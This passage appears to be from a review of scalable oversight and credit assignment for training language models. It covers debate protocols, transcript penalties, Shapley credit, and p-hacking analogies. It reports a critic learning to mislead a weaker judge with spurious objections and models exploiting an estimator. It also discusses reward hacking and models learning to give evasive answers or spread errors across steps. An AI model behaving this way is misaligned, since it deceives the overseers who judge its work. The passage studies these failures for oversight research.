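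Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work these checks take by putting each question to a saved copy of the AI system, as in cross-examination. They tested this on computations that used up to 67 million answers from a small program that recognises handwritten digits. The checker typically looked up about 76 of those answers, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. Checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as running it directly, not counting a one-time preparation. These computations were sturdy by design, so the test measures the method's speed but not how many real arguments it suits.

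### Training a prover and an estimator

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, June 2026) reported the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and two larger models judged the final sub-claims.

The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. Guan and Hou print a debate from the 3-billion-parameter version in which the first sub-claim doesn't represent the main claim and the next has little to do with the first. The estimator's probabilities in that debate stay close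 to 50 percent, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which make honesty the best strategy in theory don't necessarily lead a model to learn it. They describe the failure as structural rather than a result of small scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the incentives can't be tested on models that can't write relevant sub-claims. They also say in their abstract that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but that is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

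Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on sub-claims rather than to minimise the prover's reward. Such verdicts would be unavailable or unreliable for the questions that debate is meant for. The argument trees were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not plant a hidden flaw in any of the tests. They acknowledge both limitations and propose testing obfuscated arguments only after the estimator has been trained successfully on clean sub-claims.

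Simpler forms of debate have worked better in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied models that learn from another model's ratings and can come to exploit its mistakes. Training with debate kept the judge accurate for longer, raised the best accuracy the models reached and prevented the later decline. In another of the paper's experiments, on mathematical problems, the critic learned to mislead a weaker judge with spurious objections. Neither experiment used an estimator, so they don't show whether a model can learn to give the probabilities the newer protocol depends on.

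## If no step is to blame, what should be penalised or corrected?

Suppose an auditor compares a language model's long argument with the facts and finds its conclusion misleading, but can't fault any single step. A trainer who wants fewer such arguments has to decide what to penalise, and the simplest choice is the whole transcript.

### Penalising the whole transcript

A language model writes by choosing each next piece of text according to a set of probabilities, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ that produce them. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the transcript $y$, made up of steps $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Let $R(y)$ be its reward, which is negative if the auditor finds it misleading. The average reward rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, which is

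$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Bigr].$$

The second equality holds because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and because a transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This formula, the *policy gradient*, needs only one score for the whole transcript. The trainer makes every step of a penalised transcript less likely and every step of a rewarded one more likely, and the average update equals the true gradient.

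The school repairs show why. Suppose a model makes the ten estimates and is equally likely to write the true $10,500 or the builder's $9,500 for each. With a budget of $100,000, it wrongly concludes that the school can afford the repairs whenever five or more estimates are low. This happens in 62 percent of all transcripts, 75 percent of those with a low roof estimate and 50 percent of those with the right one. Over many transcripts, the trainer therefore penalises the low estimate more often than the right one for each repair.

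Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *InT* that such training discourages the correct steps in failed attempts. This is true of any single transcript, but training also encourages the same steps when they appear in successful attempts, and only the net effect matters in the long run.

A bigger problem is that the trainer learns nothing if every transcript fails. If the model chose the low figure 99 percent of the time, almost every conclusion would be wrong, and correcting one estimate would hardly ever change that. The trainer can avoid this by making the penalty proportional to the error in the total, so that each low estimate adds the same amount to the penalty whatever the others are. A yes-or-no audit doesn't record the size of the error. Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty with olympiad problems. At the start of training, their model failed every attempt at more than 80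 percent of them, which left no better attempt to learn from.

### How length and rare audits add noise

The penalty for one step also depends on all the other steps, which makes that step's effect hard to see. With a proportional penalty, a low roof estimate adds 1 to the penalty (in thousands of dollars), while the other nine estimates together typically move it by 1.5 in either direction. The trainer needs about 36 transcripts before the roof's effect is twice its standard error. For $N$ independent steps, the trainer needs about $4(N-1)$ transcripts, or about 4,000 for a thousand steps.

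Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove a similar result for rewards between 0 and 1, where the upper bound on the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) adds that a single reward at the end amplifies this noise, and that a surge in update size can make training collapse.

Rare audits make the noise worse. If the trainer audits one transcript in a hundred and multiplies the penalties by a hundred to compensate, the average signal stays the same but its variance is about a hundred times larger. The trainer then needs a hundred times as many transcripts to average out the noise, which means doing as many audits as before. With 50 transcripts per batch, about 60 percent of batches would contain no audited transcript, and in the rest a single penalty of a hundred times the usual size could dominate the batch. It is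 safer to train only on the audited transcripts and keep the penalty at its usual size.

Trainers often reduce noise with a *critic*, a second model that predicts from an unfinished transcript how well it will turn out. They can then credit individual steps using these predictions, but a critic that is often wrong will push training in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update based on $B$ transcripts matches the ideal direction by

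$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the match that remains once the noise has averaged out. Suppose a critic gives $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while whole-transcript rewards give $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 100 transcripts the critic does better, by 0.57 to 0.30. With 10,000 it does worse, by 0.80 to 0.95. The two are equal at 1,500.

Wei and colleagues found this pattern in more than 1,200 training runs. In a pendulum-balancing task, they compared a method that relied heavily on a critic with one that gave every action in an attempt equal credit. The equal-credit method took the lead at 4 attempts per update when each attempt had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200. In a harder task with 200 actions, methods that relied less on the critic were still ahead at 65,536. So a trainer can avoid blaming individual steps, but for long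 arguments this may require far more data than anyone can collect.

### What happens when the trainer blames the wrong step

Penalising one likely step to save data can replace a small error with a larger one. Suppose the model understates the cost of all ten repairs, and the trainer corrects only the roof estimate. Raising it to the true cost brings the total to $96,000. The school still appears able to pay, so the trainer penalises the roof estimate again, although it is now right. The penalties stop only when it exceeds $14,500, which is 38 percent too high. The model then reaches the right verdict because one large error offsets nine small ones, and more data would reinforce this.

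Rewarding the steps that pass inspection can also do harm. If a trainer gives 1 point for a true conclusion and 0.1 for each acceptable step, an argument with a false conclusion and 20 acceptable steps earns 2 points, while one with a true conclusion and five acceptable steps earns 1.5. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the best strategy is sure to stay the best if each extra reward equals the change in a potential, which is some measure of the current position. With any other kind of extra reward, a worse strategy may earn the most unless the task has special features. Rewarding changes in potential doesn't encourage padding, because steps that lead nowhere add nothing to the total.

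### Credit by change in expected success

An obvious potential is the chance of reaching the right answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, describes a step's contribution as the change it makes to the predicted result. If $V_t$ is the chance of success after step $t$, then

$$c_t=V_t-V_{t-1},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t=V_T-V_0.$$

Suppose the chance of a right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.05 over 90 equal steps. Each step lowers it by 0.01, so a trainer who flags only drops above 0.1 will flag none of them. If the trainer instead penalises each step by the amount it lowers the chance, the penalties add up to 0.90, the full decline.

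Methods that look for sharp falls in the chance of success would miss an error spread across many steps. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that repeatedly splits a solution until the chance of success changes by less than a set amount within each piece. It then keeps only single tokens (words or parts of words) where the chance changes sharply. With a limit of 0.2, the search would split the 90 steps into eight pieces that each lose about 0.11, and would keep no tokens.

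Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, estimated the chance of success after every token by letting the model finish the solution 64 times. They flagged falls larger than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error, which raised the threshold to between 0.18 and 0.24. Even if their estimates were exact, five falls of 0.18 in a row would go unflagged. Measuring 1,610 solutions took 4,047 hours of processor time. To tell a fall of 0.01 from chance, they would have needed about 13,500 continuations per token where the chance of success was near 0.5. Comparing only the start of the decline with its end would take a few dozen.

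However, mathematical solutions seldom decline so evenly. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that the chance of success rises and falls as a model works, and that most of the difficulty lies in a few steps. Ko and colleagues also showed that sharp falls matter. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60 percent of the time when it resumed a failed solution to a grade-school problem just before the first flagged token, and 23 percent when it resumed just after. But the flagged token was not always the mistake, and 32 percent of solutions with a flagged token still reached the right answer.

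Like rerunning an agent, this kind of credit misses an error that the model makes every time, because the chance of success is near zero from the start and no step lowers it. Ko and colleagues saw this in 30 failed solutions that a small model wrote for hard competition problems. The model's chance of success never reached 5 percent.

### Dividing the penalty

A trainer could also divide the penalty equally among the steps. If each step is adjusted only by its own share, this is a smaller version of the whole-transcript penalty, and it penalises accurate steps as much as inaccurate ones. The Shapley value gives the same shares only when all the errors are equal, as in the 90-step decline. In the earlier case where one repair estimate is 6 too low, four are 1 too low and five are right, the trainer might set a penalty of 10, the error in the total. Equal division would give every estimate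 a penalty of 1, while the Shapley value would give 6 to the worst estimate, 1 to each of the four and nothing to the five that are right.

| Rule | The large error | Each small error | Each right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, based on the size of the total error | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, based on whether the school can pay | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The method in the middle row is the most useful for training because it penalises every error in proportion to its size. But calculating each step's share exactly requires knowing what would happen if each possible group of steps were corrected. Ten steps have 1,024 possible groups and 90 steps have more than $10^{27}$, so in practice the trainer can only estimate the shares.

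*SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values as rewards for parts of a model's answer, in place of the final reward or mixed with it. These rewards add up to the original reward, so an answer can't earn more by having more parts. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a related value to give more credit to a skilful choice than to a lucky one. An ordinary penalty can't separate skill from luck in a single transcript, and would spare a builder whose large errors happened to cancel.

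### Correcting the first critical error

Yang and colleagues have the model repair a failed solution instead of penalising it. The model compares its attempt with a reference solution, finds the first critical error and writes one replacement step. They then train the model to produce the sound steps before the error followed by the replacement, and afterwards apply ordinary training on final answers.

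The repairs helped with problems the model could hardly ever solve. It solved 29 of 334 problems at least once in 32 tries when it continued from its own wrong step, and 80 when it continued from the replacement step. Without the reference solution, it solved 47.

| | Before training | Final-answer rewards only | Repairs, then final-answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems (IMO-AnswerBench) | 11.7% | 23.5% | 25.6% |
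| Average of four tests | 25.1% | 32.0% | 34.9% |

The averages exclude the training problems, which Yang and colleagues include in theirs. Repairs improved the results on all four tests, but most of the overall improvement came from rewards that don't locate any error.

A *critical error* in this method is a factual mistake or logical fallacy that the solution never recovers from. An argument whose steps are all acceptable has no such error, so the model would have nothing to replace. One version of the instructions comes closer to what a diffuse error requires, because it asks for every place where a rewritten step would lead to the right answer, before or after the error, and allows that an "entire region" may be valid. The best place to intervene may therefore be somewhere other than the error. In such cases, *HPFA* (2026) follows the usual convention of blaming the earliest step whose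 repair corrects the result.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model identifies its first wrong step without a reference solution, goes back to just before it and writes several new endings. Training then favours the endings that succeed. One of the two models tested did best with this method on seven of ten tests, and the other on six. Going back to a random step worked about as well as not going back at all.

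On programming problems, about half of the steps that one model named as the error came after the real error. When the model restarted early enough to redo the real error, at least one of four new endings succeeded 29 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when it restarted too late. Restarting earlier than necessary does much less harm, because the model rewrites everything after that point. This could even repair an error spread across many steps, since the model can correct many small errors at once without anyone deciding which were to blame. The theory behind the method is less encouraging for such errors, because it assumes that a better choice at some single step would raise the expected reward by at least a set amount. If there is no such step, the method makes no update.

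### Blaming the rule behind the steps

At the Vancouver exchange, a programmer could correct a million small errors by changing the instruction that cut off decimals. An arguer may follow a similar rule, such as choosing whichever defensible figure favours the conclusion. The trainer can then try to change that rule without deciding whether any single choice was wrong.

This also needs much less data. The estimate of $4(N-1)$ transcripts assumes the model learns each choice separately. If one tendency controls all $N$ choices, each transcript contains $N$ examples of it, and about eight transcripts are enough however long the argument is. Language models fall between these two cases, because the same parameters produce every step but respond differently to each context. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) randomly changes a model's parameters and scores whole runs of each altered version. This removes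 one source of noise that grows with the number of turns, although long tasks can still be harder to learn for other reasons.

An auditor can look for the rule by checking which way the doubtful choices went. If an impartial arguer would favour the conclusion half the time, the chance of favouring it in all 20 of 20 independent choices is about one in a million. The auditor should still ask for an explanation, because an engineer may have good reason to choose the heavier load every time. Anyone who has measured the bias can also correct the result. The surveyor whose lengths averaged a centimetre too long could subtract about ten metres from the total without measuring all 1,024 sections again.

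### Four defensible choices in data analysis

Scientists have dealt with the same problem. In 2011 a leading psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show that people can sense the future. According to *Study preregistration*, critics noticed that Bem's methods resembled those of much mainstream research, which might therefore be producing false results too.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how easily this could happen. Psychologists usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher could meet that threshold by making common choices after seeing the data.

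| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people to each group if the first result falls short | 7.7% |
| Take gender into account, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three groups, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The real figure is much higher than the 26.5 percent given by adding up the four separate increases, because each choice multiplies the number of analyses the researcher can try. A reviewer could defend any of the choices, and removing just one would leave the rate far above 5 percent.

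Simmons and colleagues then used data from real students to show, falsely, that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people almost a year and a half younger. Their first report was true but left out a third song, most of the questions they had asked, and the fact that they checked the results after about every ten people. The effect was significant only when they adjusted for the age of each student's father.

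Simmons and colleagues propose disclosure as the remedy. Authors would have to list every measure and group, say when they decided to stop collecting data, and give the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. Reviewers should tolerate less tidy results, since demanding perfect ones encourages selective reporting. Simmons and colleagues rejected tightening the significance threshold for each extra choice, because nobody can say how many choices a researcher had. An error budget has the same weakness, since it requires a list of the steps.

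Disclosure lets readers see a researcher's choices but doesn't make those choices impartial, and it can't reveal studies that nobody published. *Preregistration*, which means recording the plan before seeing the data, prevents the result from influencing the planned choices, though they may still be poor. Reporting every reasonable analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on such choices, although all the analyses may share a flaw, such as an unrepresentative sample.

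The evidence that these reforms work is mixed. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) call the improvements in their field dramatic, but they are judging reforms they helped start. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. Contrary to their expectations and to earlier research, the preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. Researchers chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that preregistration alone removes the bias, and a plan that leaves the important choices open would not remove it even in theory.

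### Do whole-transcript penalties punish honest long arguments?

If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that makes the conclusion false, an honest arguer reaches a false conclusion in 10 percent of ten-step arguments and 63 percent of hundred-step ones. If a true conclusion scores 1 point and a false one loses 1, ten-step arguments average 0.81 points and hundred-step ones average -0.27. A model that declines to answer, or says something too vague to be wrong, scores 0. Training on this score would therefore teach a model to avoid long arguments even when a question needs one.

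Comparing arguments only with others on the same question removes part of this unfairness, because a hard question lowers the score of every attempt. But it doesn't help if some of those attempts are short and evasive, so the auditor also has to require an answer definite enough to check.

Trainers can go further with a proper scoring rule, which penalises overconfidence rather than error itself. Suppose the arguer states a probability for the conclusion and loses the square of the difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the conclusion is true, 0 if false). On average, an honest arguer who gives the hundred-step conclusion a probability of 37 percent loses 0.23 points, someone who always says 50 percent loses 0.25, and someone who claims 90 percent for the same argument loses 0.52. The honest arguer now does better than the one who always says 50 percent, but only slightly,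 so a trainer who wants useful long arguments may need to reward informative answers more strongly.

Dividing each penalty by the number of steps would protect long arguments, including misleading ones. Each step in a false argument of a thousand steps would receive a hundredth of the penalty given to each step in a false argument of ten, so a model could learn to spread the same error over more steps.
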